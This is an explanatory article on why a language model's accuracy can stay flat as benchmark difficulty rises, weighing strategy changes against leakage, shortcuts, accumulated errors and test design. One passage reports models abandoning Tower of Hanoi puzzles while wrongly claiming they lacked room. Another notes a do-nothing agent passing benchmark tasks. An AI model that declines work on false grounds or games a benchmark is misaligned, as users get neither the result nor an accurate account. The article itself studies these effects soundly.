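# Flat performance across rising difficulty in language models: change of strategy or benchmark artefact

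## What a flat curve is and how it could arise

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and answers questions by generating text. Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers. Many benchmarks include easier and harder versions of the same kind of problem, and accuracy normally falls as the problems get harder. Sometimes one model's accuracy stays level while other models' accuracy falls. This may mean that the model solves the problems in a different way, but the same scores can also come from leaked answers, a flaw in the problems, or a test that stops at too low a difficulty.

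In an invented test, each problem states how many coins are in each of five coloured boxes and then lists moves, such as taking three coins from the red box and putting them in the blue one. The model has to say how many coins are in the red box at the end. The shortest problems have 5 moves and the longest have 50. Two models answer 90% of the shortest problems correctly and 10% of the longest. A third model answers 90% correctly at every length.

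The number of moves is the *difficulty axis* of this test, the property that its makers vary to make the problems harder. The third model has a *flat curve*, meaning that its accuracy does not fall measurably along the difficulty axis over the range tested. A real fall could still be too small to measure. If the test has 100 problems at each length, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of three percentage points, so a real fall of five points could easily be mistaken for noise. The scores also don't show whether accuracy falls beyond 50 moves. The other two models come close to a *collapse*, a fall of accuracy to near zero beyond some level of difficulty.

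A *strategy* is the procedure a model uses to get from the problem to its answer. One strategy for the coins is to update all five boxes after every move. Another is to follow only the moves that touch the red box. A model makes a *strategy switch* when it changes its procedure as the problems get harder, or when it uses a different procedure from other models.

A *shortcut* is a cue in the problem or its format that gives the answer without the work the benchmark is meant to test. If the last number in the text always equaled the final content of the red box, a model could copy it and ignore the moves. *Leakage* is access to the test problems or their answers, either in the model's training text or during the test. The line between a shortcut and a clever strategy depends partly on the purpose of the test. Ignoring the other four boxes gives correct answers on any coin problem of this kind,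 whereas copying the last number works only where that pattern holds. But if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can keep track of five things at once, ignoring four of them also defeats its purpose.

A *benchmark artefact* is a pattern in scores caused by how people built, exposed or scored the test, rather than by the ability the test is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), on the design of language-model benchmarks, uses psychologists' term for the underlying concern, *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

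### From a flat curve to a different strategy

Spelled out, the inference about the third model runs as follows:

1. Adding moves makes the problems harder.
2. The two failing models fail because the problems are harder.
3. The third model does not get worse.
4. So the third model must work differently from the other two.

The first premise seems to hold for the coins-in-boxes task, but people's intuitive measures of difficulty often fit language models badly. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) applied item response theory to the existing results of thousands of models on six sets of questions. This method, taken from educational testing, estimates how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The number of steps in the solution had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for the models on GSM8K, a set of school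 arithmetic problems, but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Sorting the MATH problems by number of steps would therefore not have put them in order of difficulty for the models.

Length can also be a proxy for some other feature that makes a problem hard. In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that the shape of the calculation predicted difficulty better than how many numbers it contained. Calculations that split evenly into two parts were the easiest to learn, and those with a single number in front of a long bracket were the hardest. Likewise, in the puzzle experiments in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), models collapsed earlier on Checker Jumping than on the Tower of Hanoi, even though Checker Jumping takes fewer moves.

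A difficulty axis may even add no work. *CombEval* (2026) presents a generator of counting problems and checks their difficulty by timing a conventional solver program. When the nesting of operations rose from one level to four, with no constraints to satisfy, the solver became slightly faster, whereas adding objects or constraints slowed it exponentially. Deeper nesting might still be harder for a language model, since a solver's running time doesn't measure what is hard for a model. But a flat curve along that axis would be weak evidence of anything unusual.

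The second premise concerns the models that fail. The two weaker models in the coin test may have a limit on how much they can write and reach it at around 30 moves. If so, their scores would fall steeply, but the fall would be weak evidence about how they track coins. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) reports something similar on PROLONG, a benchmark the researchers built from small logic programs. In each problem, the model must decide whether a statement follows from a set of rules and facts, and difficulty is measured by the depth of the proof, from 0 to 22. The Qwen3.5 models failed mainly because they reached their output limit before giving an answer. This happened even at depth 10, where the problem takes up about 2,500 tokens (word fragments) and the models could write 82,000.

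Depth in PROLONG also correlates almost perfectly with text length (0.97), because a longer proof needs more rules. To separate the two effects, Al-Negheimish and colleagues generated 50 programs of similar length, around 2,600 tokens, and asked questions of different depth about each. The average accuracy of four open models still fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68% at depth 10, so depth lowers accuracy even when length barely changes. Length also lowers accuracy, since the same models scored 99% at depth 0 when the program was only 133 tokens long. A model that handled long texts better than others would therefore have a flatter curve on the original benchmark, even if it did the logic in the same way.

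Sometimes the harder problems have no solution. River Crossing is a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the puzzle is unsolvable with more than five pairs and a three-seat boat, and that the original experiments included such cases. Every model is marked as failing these items. *The Illusion of Thinking* replies that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves. That reply seems fair about the collapse, since the impossible items affect only the far end of the curve. They would matter a great deal if some model had scored well there.

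The third premise, that accuracy does not fall, is the most sensitive to the range of depths tested. On PROLONG, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed highly accurate up to depth 16, then dropped to 67% at depth 20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 stayed competitive with it through depth 12 but ended near 50%, which is chance level on a question with two possible answers. If the benchmark had ended at depth 12, both models would have seemed to hold up as depth increased, and if it had ended at depth 16, only GPT-5.5 would have. It runs to depth 22, and no model holds up over that full range.

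Gaps within the range of difficulty cause a similar problem. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) notes that a benchmark has questions at only finitely many difficulty levels and may have few or none across whole intervals. If most questions are easy, two models can look tied even if they differ widely on the hard ones.

A test can also be too weak to detect a real fall in performance. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, every model scored lower on the templates marked Advanced than on those marked Easy. But with only 34 Advanced templates and 58 Easy ones, the gap after correction for multiple comparisons was statistically significant for one model under one statistical test and for four under another. The fall was clearer when the same problems were sorted by length of derivation. Across all the models, each further step in the reference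 solution raised the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth. Someone who looked only at the difficulty labels would have judged several models' performance to be flat, although most of those models probably did do worse on harder problems.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow, because the third model may work the same way as the other two and make fewer mistakes. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that the accuracy of final answers is not enough to identify the process behind them, because recall, association and step-by-step search can all produce the same correct answer.

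There is some direct evidence that a model's methods can vary independently of its accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) introduces a benchmark whose problems allow several kinds of solution, and a score for how varied a model's solutions are. On the three easiest levels, leading models answered 99% of the questions correctly, with an average variety score of 0.23. The most varied of the small models scored 0.57 for variety and answered 27% of its questions correctly. Variety also changed from level to level in settings where accuracy stayed near its maximum. A flat accuracy curve therefore doesn't show whether a model changed its method.

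### The rival explanations

At least seven things could keep the third model at 90% on the coin problems.

- With a low error rate over too short a range, the model updates every box as the others do but slips so rarely, say once in ten thousand moves, that 45 extra moves cost it less than half a percentage point.
- With a different valid strategy, the model follows only the moves that touch the red box, and the longer problems happen to contain no more of those.
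- With an external tool, the model writes a short program, and a computer carries out 50 moves as reliably as 5.
- With a shortcut, the model copies the last number in the text, which is as easy in a long problem as in a short one.
- With leakage, the model recalls or looks up the answer, and the answer to a 50-move problem is no longer than the answer to a 5-move one.
- With constant answering, the model always writes zero, and the red box ends up empty in nine problems out of ten at every length.
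- With an axis that is not hard for this model, its errors all have some other cause, such as ambiguous wording in one problem out of ten, and that cause is equally common at every length.

Constant answering occurs in current benchmarks. On the deeper PROLONG problems, several models increasingly answered that the statement could not be proved, whether or not it could. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements. It also correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable ones, so on a test of unprovable statements alone, its curve would hardly have fallen. The makers of the test had made each of these statements unprovable by altering one fact. Al-Negheimish and colleagues checked the model's reasoning traces, the text it writes while working towards an answer, and found that only 11% of those behind the correct rejections named the missing fact.

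Half of the statements in PROLONG are provable and half are unprovable, so a model that always gives the same answer scores only 50%. Other tests need a special check for this habit. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) separates a model's bias toward Yes or No from its ability to judge the content. Most of the 29 models consistently favoured one of the two words, and only nine scored above the benchmark's minimum for competence.

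In tests of agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer), the constant answer can be to do nothing. τ-bench simulates customer service and checks whether the customer database is in the right state at the end. When the right response is to refuse a request, the database should not change, so an agent that does nothing passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent succeeds on 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. If harder tasks called for refusal more often, its success rate would rise with difficulty.

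Leakage varies in strength. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish dataset contamination, where the training text contains the test items or near copies of them, from task contamination, where it contains the benchmark's own practice examples. With dataset contamination, the model can reproduce memorized answers. With task contamination, it may have trained on so many similar problems that it can apply a familiar pattern to problems meant to require new reasoning.

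A model can also encounter answers during the test, for instance on a web page it opens. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) calls for a separate check for this, because a benchmark can verify that an agent reached the right outcome without showing whether it relied on target information it encountered during the test.

### Why it can be both

A flat curve can reflect both a change of strategy and a benchmark artefact, although the two are often presented as alternatives. A change of strategy is a change in what the model does, whereas a score is an artefact if it doesn't measure the intended ability. A model that recalls leaked answers where other models calculate has changed strategy, and its score is also an artefact. The same is true of a model that copies the last number. A model that runs a program has changed strategy too, but whether its score is an artefact depends on what the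 test was for. Someone who wants coin totals has no reason to object to the program, but the score doesn't show how far the model can calculate unaided.

A flat curve can also have more than one cause. The third model might track coins properly up to 20 moves and copy after that, or it might recall the published problems and work out the rest. Its average score would still be flat at 90%, although no single explanation would fit every problem.

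### An earlier case: alphabet arithmetic

Psychologists faced this problem decades ago when studying people, though they measured solution time rather than accuracy. In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, Logan (1988) asked people to verify sums such as A + 5 = F, where 5 means five letters further along the alphabet. Beginners count through the letters (B, C, D, E, F) and typically take 400 to 500 milliseconds longer for each extra step, so plotting their solution time against the number added gives a steep line.

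In the experiment, each person practised with ten letters and the numbers 2 to 5 over 12 sessions, and saw every equation 72 times. By the end, the line was almost flat. Logan attributed this to a change of strategy. Each encounter with a problem leaves its own trace in memory, and after enough encounters people retrieve the answer in a single step instead of counting. Retrieval takes about as long for A + 5 as for A + 2.

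Faster counting could also have flattened the line, so participants did a further session with letters from the half of the alphabet they had not practised. The slope went back up to about 400 milliseconds per count. A general improvement in counting should have carried over to the new letters, so what people had learned was specific to the items they had practised.

Accuracy would have shown very little of this. In *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks*, Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues trained 19 students for 25 sessions. Between the first and last sessions, the students' average time per problem halved, while their accuracy rose only from 96% to 99%.

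Thevenot and colleagues also dispute that the line ever became as flat as the recall theory requires. In *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic*, Logan and Klapp's (1991) fuller report of the original work, the slope for eight participants fell from 486 to 45 milliseconds per unit, which looks too fast for counting. But several of Logan's subjects said they had deliberately memorised the problems with 5, the largest number, because they were the hardest. Logan himself had remembered A + 5 = F by thinking of the psychologist A. F. Sanders. Quick answers to the problems with 5 reduce the slope of the whole line. Without those problems, the 1991 slope was still about 125 milliseconds per unit, roughly the speed at which people recite letters.

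The 19 students showed the same pattern more strongly. Their final slope was 108 milliseconds per unit with all problems included and 217 without the fives. Six never showed a drop for the largest number, and their times still rose by 265 milliseconds per unit after 25 sessions. When a second experiment extended the range to 6, the drop moved from the fives to the sixes. So the flattening came partly from a real switch to recall, by some people and mostly on the hardest items, and partly from fitting one line through problems that people were solving in two ways.

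More recent work is consistent with both explanations. *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) describes a simulated learner that chooses between counting and recall based on which it expects to be quicker. The model reproduces the finding that people memorise larger problems earlier, and it still uses both counting and recall at the end of training. Its counting also gets faster with practice along a particular stretch of the alphabet. If people's counting does the same, the return of the steep slope on new letters is less decisive evidence of recall than it first appeared, because well-practised counting from A to J would not help much with K to T. Unpractised items show whether a flat curve depends on experience with particular material, but further evidence, such as the pattern of times for each person and each problem, is needed to tell whether people remember the answers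 or have a faster procedure.

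## Long repetitive tasks and the Tower of Hanoi: a low error rate that looks flat

The simplest rival explanation for a flat curve is that the error rate is too low to show over the range tested. Tasks that repeat one simple operation many times, such as adding long numbers, are useful for studying this because researchers can make them as long as they like. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested three models on eight such tasks. On most tasks, one model stayed accurate at much greater lengths than the other two, but the same two-parameter formula described almost all of the accuracy curves.

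### How small errors add up to a sudden fall

Language models use a mechanism called attention to weigh how much each earlier token matters for the next one. When a model adds two long numbers, each step requires only one digit from each number and the carry. The formula rests on Raju and Netrapalli's assumption that a little attention also goes to the irrelevant digits, which pushes the model's internal result slightly away from the correct one. A small deviation does no harm, because the model has to choose one token from a fixed list and the correct digit is still the closest match. The model writes a wrong digit only when the deviation crosses a threshold.

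If errors at different steps were independent, a model that gets each step right with probability p would complete c steps correctly with probability p^c. Raju and Netrapalli report that a formula of this kind fits their data poorly. A model uses the same attention settings throughout its answer, so it tends to misread similar tokens in the same way, and the deviations add up where independent ones would partly cancel. Raju and Netrapalli therefore assume that the largest deviation grows in proportion to the length of the task, c, and that deviations follow a normal distribution. The probability of an answer without a single mistake is then

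accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here γ(s, x) is the integral of t^(s−1)·e^(−t) from 0 to x, and Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity, so the ratio lies between 0 and 1. The noise rate r is the average squared deviation on a task of length 1, divided by the squared threshold. q is the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. While rc² is far below 1, accuracy stays extremely close to 100%. As rc² approaches and passes 1, accuracy drops, and on very long tasks it falls in proportion to 1/c^q.

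When q is 2, the formula simplifies to accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table shows the results for two invented models, one with a noise rate a hundred times lower than the other.

| Length of task (c) | Accuracy with r = 10⁻⁴ | Accuracy with r = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 22% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 4% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 22% |

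On a test with tasks of 50 to 200 steps, the first model's accuracy nearly collapses, while the second's looks flat. Neither model has changed strategy. Their accuracy follows the same curve, but the second model falls to any given accuracy at ten times the task length.

The real models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1, all of which write a reasoning trace before they answer. Raju and Netrapalli used about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each model at each length. The tasks were:

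- reversing a list;
- repeatedly multiplying a running value by one number and adding another;
- picking the numbers in a list that have the largest sum, with no two of them adjacent;
- listing moves in the Tower of Hanoi;
- adding decimal numbers;
- adding decimal numbers by a prescribed procedure;
- adding binary numbers;
- multiplying 7,869 by a number of increasing length.

The Tower of Hanoi results show how the range of a test can make one model stand out. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time and cannot put a larger disk on a smaller one. Raju and Netrapalli asked for the first c moves of the ten-disk puzzle. They gave the models a rule for finding each move and labelled the disks in random order so that a memorized solution would not help. The fitted q was close to 3 for all three models, while r was 0.000075 for Gemini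 2.5 Pro, 0.00026 for Flash and 0.00088 for R1.

With these values, the formula gives all three models nearly 100% for 10 moves. For 50 moves, it gives 99.9% for Pro, 80% for Flash and 26% for R1. A test that ran from 10 to 50 moves would therefore have produced one flat curve and two falling ones. For 200 moves, the formula gives 20% for Pro.

The shared formula can explain Pro's longer plateau without a different strategy, but it doesn't show that the three models work in the same way. In another experiment, Raju and Netrapalli had Flash multiply by turning the numbers into polynomials, which labels each digit and makes it harder to confuse with the others. The formula describes both methods, but the noise rate r fell from 0.022 to 0.0038. For a ten-digit number, the fitted values correspond to a rise in accuracy from about 32% to 97%. So a change of procedure can lower the noise rate without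 changing the type of curve.

The good fit also doesn't prove that errors accumulate in the way described. A version of the formula that treats deviations as independent, replacing rc² with rc, fits the data equally well overall. The parameter q is hard to interpret too. On the task of repeated multiplication and addition, the best-fitting value of q was 13.9 for Flash and 1.0 for Pro, although both models had the same 19 possible values at each step.

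The formula failed completely in one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that Pro may use different algorithms for numbers of different lengths, which would be a real strategy switch. When they made it follow a prescribed procedure, its accuracy fitted the formula. That supports their suggestion, but the new prompt changed more than the choice of algorithm, and direct evidence would require examining what the model does at each length. The flat stretches in the other tasks, unlike this irregular curve, can be explained without a strategy switch.

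Newer models show the same pattern at greater lengths. In *XLGoBench*, Jain, Jyothi and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 and GLM-5.1 on five kinds of puzzle, and it accounted for more than 97% of the variation in accuracy in every case. In one puzzle, a merchant's wealth changes through a series of transactions that the text lists out of order. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on this puzzle fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the number of transactions rose from 100 to 600, so a test that stopped at 100 would have missed the fall.

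Plain counting can produce an even sharper drop in accuracy. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that one leading model counted repeated items correctly at every length up to 317, apart from a few isolated slips, and then went from success to failure over a narrow range of lengths. Where the drop occurs also depends on how the items are separated. One model could count copies of the letter "a" up to 89 when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs. A test of up to 50 items would therefore have shown flat performance with commas and a drop with section signs.

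Small differences between models can also grow because errors lead to more errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so the models only had to carry it out. The models were more likely to make mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but thinking before answering reduced it.

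Even without this effect, a small improvement in accuracy per step lets a model complete much longer tasks. If steps were independent, a model that was right 99% of the time would have an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that was right 99.9% of the time would have an even chance of completing 693. A model that makes its first mistake late also spends less of the task reading its own mistakes. Its performance could therefore stay flat well beyond the point where a slightly weaker model fails, even if both follow the same procedure.

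### How many problems it takes to show that a curve is flat

Suppose a test has 50 problems at each level, and a model answers 45 correctly at both the easiest and hardest levels. The observed difference is zero, but its standard error is six percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±12 points. The result is therefore compatible with a true fall from 90% to 78%. With 200 problems per level, as in most of Raju and Netrapalli's experiments, the interval would be about ±6 points.

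An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero. A small test will often fail to do this even when there is a real difference, but people commonly take the failure to mean there is none. In an *equivalence test*, the researcher must instead show that any difference is too small to matter. Before seeing the results, the researcher decides how large a change would matter, say five percentage points, and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5. If it does, the data rule out a rise or fall of five points or more.

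The invented test with 50 problems per level fails this check. The 90% interval for the difference between the two scores is about ±10 points, even though the scores are identical. If the model's true accuracy is 90% at both levels, the researcher needs about 620 problems per level to have an 80% chance of passing. If only a fall matters, the researcher needs just one of the two checks, and about 450 problems per level is enough.

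A model that answers 50 out of 50 questions correctly could still have a true error rate of nearly 6%.

Testing longer problems is often a more efficient way to reveal a decline than testing more problems. For the invented model with r = 10⁻⁶, the formula predicts a wrong answer at 200 steps about once in 72 billion attempts, so no practical number of problems would reveal the decline between 50 and 200 steps. At 1,000 steps, the model fails more than a third of the time, and 20 problems would probably be enough to show the decline.

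### Apple's experiments with the Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, used the Tower of Hanoi as one of its four puzzles. It mainly compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models that write a long reasoning trace with versions that don't, and it also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each number of disks, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator carried out the listed moves one by one. A single illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but the solution did not have to be the shortest.

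With thinking turned on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at five disks. The reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. R1 still solved 18% of the puzzles at eight disks and collapsed at nine. The versions without a reasoning trace collapsed earlier. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models wrote shorter traces, though they had plenty of room for longer ones. When Apple's researchers put a complete algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same point. The researchers concluded that the models have basic limits in exact computation and following logical steps.

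How steep the collapse looks depends partly on which measure of difficulty is plotted. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. Under the error formula, the invented model with r = 10⁻⁴ would solve over 99.9% of puzzles with five disks, 92% with six, 46% with seven, 14% with eight and 4% with nine. Its noise rate never changes, but the steady accumulation of small errors looks like a sudden breakdown when plotted against the number of disks.

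Raju and Netrapalli suggest that this explains Apple's result. In their version of the task, the model only had to apply a given rule to each move, and accuracy still collapsed along the predicted curve. If the difficulty lies in carrying out hundreds of moves without an error, that would explain why the algorithm Apple gave its models didn't help.

Apple's researchers considered whether the length of the answers caused the collapse. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and a long answer gives them more chances to choose badly. When the researchers turned off this randomness for R1, the model collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks. That is good evidence against random choice as the cause. But in Raju and Netrapalli's account, the errors are present before the model chooses a token, so the experiment doesn't rule out accumulated noise.

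Another of Apple's findings is harder to explain by a constant noise rate. With ten disks, Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves, but with twelve it made its first error before the fiftieth move. If only the number of moves mattered, the first error should come at about the same point in both puzzles. Raju and Netrapalli's experiment can't settle this because they always used ten disks and varied only the number of moves. The early errors and shorter traces suggest that the models may approach the largest puzzles differently, perhaps by working less carefully or trying to abbreviate the answer.

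### Answers that were too long to finish, or that models chose not to finish

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, June 2025) argued that the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi came from the limit on output. "C. Opus" is Claude Opus, an Anthropic language model. Lawsen later admitted that he meant the comment as obvious satire (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*). Its arguments still need an answer because other researchers have relied on them and one, about unsolvable River Crossing puzzles, was correct.

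A solution is a single list of moves. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 12 tokens per move, which comes to 3,060 tokens for eight disks and 12,276 for ten. The original comment estimated about 5 × (2ⁿ − 1)² tokens, as if the model had to write out the whole list again at every step. For eight disks, that would be about 325,000 tokens, far above the output limit. Lawsen withdrew this estimate in a corrected version, which puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks, so the output limit can't explain a collapse at eight.

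The token limit might still have affected the larger puzzles. Apple's researchers prompted the models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution in their reasoning. With ten disks, five full attempts would use almost all of the 64,000 tokens. The researchers have since removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from their results. They also point out that the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. Running out of tokens would not cause an illegal move so early.

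The corrected comment puts more weight on a different explanation, that models choose to stop. Opus and Lawsen cite someone else's replication, in which a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop there to keep the answer from getting too long. A scoring program would count this as a failure, even if the model could have continued.

One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, but Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured it with six models on puzzles of up to 12 disks. All the puzzles fitted within the models' limits. A panel of language models read the reasoning traces and identified those in which a model gave up because it supposedly lacked room for the solution. The share of failures that came from giving up differed greatly between models:

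| Model | Gave up, citing lack of room | Tried and got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

The two models that most often declined to write a full solution are the ones whose reasoning Apple studied most closely. On the hardest puzzles, both declined nearly every time. The models whose outputs cited too little room overestimated the length of their answers by about 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues then trained a model on correct solutions that contained no such statements, which reduced the behaviour by more than half, so training can change at least part of it.

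The model would probably have failed some of these abandoned puzzles even if it had tried them. A 12-disk puzzle takes 4,095 moves, and at the noise rates that Raju and Netrapalli measured, a model that wrote them all out would almost certainly make an error. The share of abandoned puzzles may also have been lower in Apple's own data, because its researchers analysed only answers in the requested format, which would exclude some refusals. Still, a model can score zero because it made an error at move 40 or because it never tried, and only the first case is evidence of how accurately it carries out moves.

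Opus and Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They report very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, but they ran too few trials to give reliable figures. Apple's researchers reply that they wanted to test whether models can carry out the steps themselves, and that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. Both points are reasonable. A correct program shows that a model can produce the procedure, but not whether the model can follow it for 32,767 moves. Asking for a program could also easily flatten the accuracy curve, since a program for 15 disks is no longer than one for 5. Running code can have the same effect. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), accuracy on very deep problems was 88% with code and about 1% without.

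### Experiments after the dispute

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, repeated the Tower of Hanoi experiment with at most eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models, with and without thinking. All the models collapsed even though no answer was cut off. Su and colleagues cite the quadratic estimate that Lawsen withdrew, but their results contradict it, since the answers took less than a tenth of the tokens it predicts for eight disks.

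In another test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 made one move at a time in a simulated puzzle that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each move. The models no longer had to track the disks or write out a long list of moves, but they started failing with a smaller number of disks than before, often because they went round in loops. With eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position repeated what it had done there about 40% of the time.

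This is evidence that answer length and losing track of the disks do not fully explain the collapse, but it is fairly weak because Su and colleagues ran each test only once. The models also saw the full history of their moves, so they may have been repeating their own mistakes, much as Sinha and colleagues describe. Showing the model only the current position and asking for one move would test this. *LEAD* (2026) includes this set-up in its comparison on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping.

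Accuracy also collapses in more recent models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 on nine puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy was high on easy versions and often dropped by more than 50% beyond a threshold that depended on the puzzle. Utsho and colleagues argue that real algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, and that an abrupt drop suggests brittle rules of thumb.

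For the Tower of Hanoi, their own calculation undermines this argument. They note that if a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of solving a puzzle with n disks is about p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1, which falls sharply as n increases. With p = 0.99, that is 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and less than 1% for nine. A model that follows the correct algorithm but gets one move in a hundred wrong would show the abrupt fall that they attribute to rules of thumb. Their "collapse" category also includes answers that were incomplete or unreadable when the model reached its output limit, and they did not raise the limit for harder puzzles.

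These disputes matter for flat curves because a flat curve usually attracts attention only when other models fail. If a new model solved the Tower of Hanoi equally well with 5 disks and with 10, it would seem to have a new ability compared with Claude Sonnet 3.7, but much of the difference might be that it writes out all 1,023 moves and Claude doesn't attempt to. A comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash would be more informative, since Flash nearly always attempted the puzzles it failed. Even then, the new model could be following the same procedure as Flash with a lower noise rate. If so, its accuracy should start to fall at 11 or 12 disks, or a few disks later.

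## Finding a sentence in a long document: a flat curve from word matching

Every extra move in the Tower of Hanoi is another chance to make a mistake, but in other tests a longer problem adds hardly any work for a model that takes a shortcut. The best-known example is the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a researcher hides a sentence (the needle) in a long, mostly unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a model about that sentence. The difficulty axis is the length of the text.

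Greg Kamradt released the code for the test in November 2023 as *Needle In A Haystack*. Arize's *The Needle In a Haystack Test* reports that the first models tested were GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The long document, or haystack, was made from essays by the investor Paul Graham. The needle, the sentence to find, said that "the best thing to do in San Francisco" is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The models had to say what the best thing to do in San Francisco is.

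Google introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. Google Cloud reports that the model found the needle more than 99.7% of the time in text of up to a million tokens, with similar results up to 10 million. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* announced three models that accept up to a million tokens. The Decoder reported that OpenAI said all three passed the needle test but acknowledged the test's limitations.

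### Why a longer text does so little harm

The question and the needle have most of their words in common. A model can look for the place where the words of the question recur and copy what comes next, without understanding the rest of the text. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points to a second cue, which is that the needle has nothing to do with the text around it and is therefore easier to find. (A model might also remember the much-published sandwich sentence, but remembered answers are a different cause, and matter more for Qwen2.5 on published mathematics problems.)

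A simplified version of attention shows why matching words works at almost any length. Suppose each token gets a score for how well it matches the question, and its share of the model's attention is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all tokens. If the needle scores s and the n irrelevant tokens all score 0, the needle's share is e^s / (e^s + n).

Suppose an exact match of words scores 15 and a looser match of meaning scores 8. With 1,000 irrelevant tokens, the exact match gets over 99.9% of the attention and the looser one gets 75%. With 32,000, the exact match still gets 99%, but the looser one gets only 9%. Each irrelevant token gets little attention, but together they take most of it from the looser match. At a million tokens, even the exact match would drop to 77%, which a test that stopped at 32,000 would not reveal. These numbers are only an illustration, because real models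 have many attention mechanisms working together.

Exact matching does fail on some long texts. *Needle Threading* (2024) had models look up one entry in a long list of random codes. GPT-4o scored between 99.8% and 100% at every length it could accept, but Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 30% at the longest. Every entry in such a list looks much like the one being sought, whereas a remark about sandwiches in an essay resembles few of the sentences around it.

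### The same test without shared words

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes most of the words shared by the question and the needle. In one example, the needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The opera house is in Dresden, so the answer is Yuki, but searching for "Dresden" won't find the sentence. A harder question is which character has been to the state of Saxony. Answering it also requires knowing that Dresden is in Saxony. By the paper's measure of word overlap, about 91% of the words in the original needle test's question also occur in the text that answers it, compared with about 7% in *NoLiMa*.

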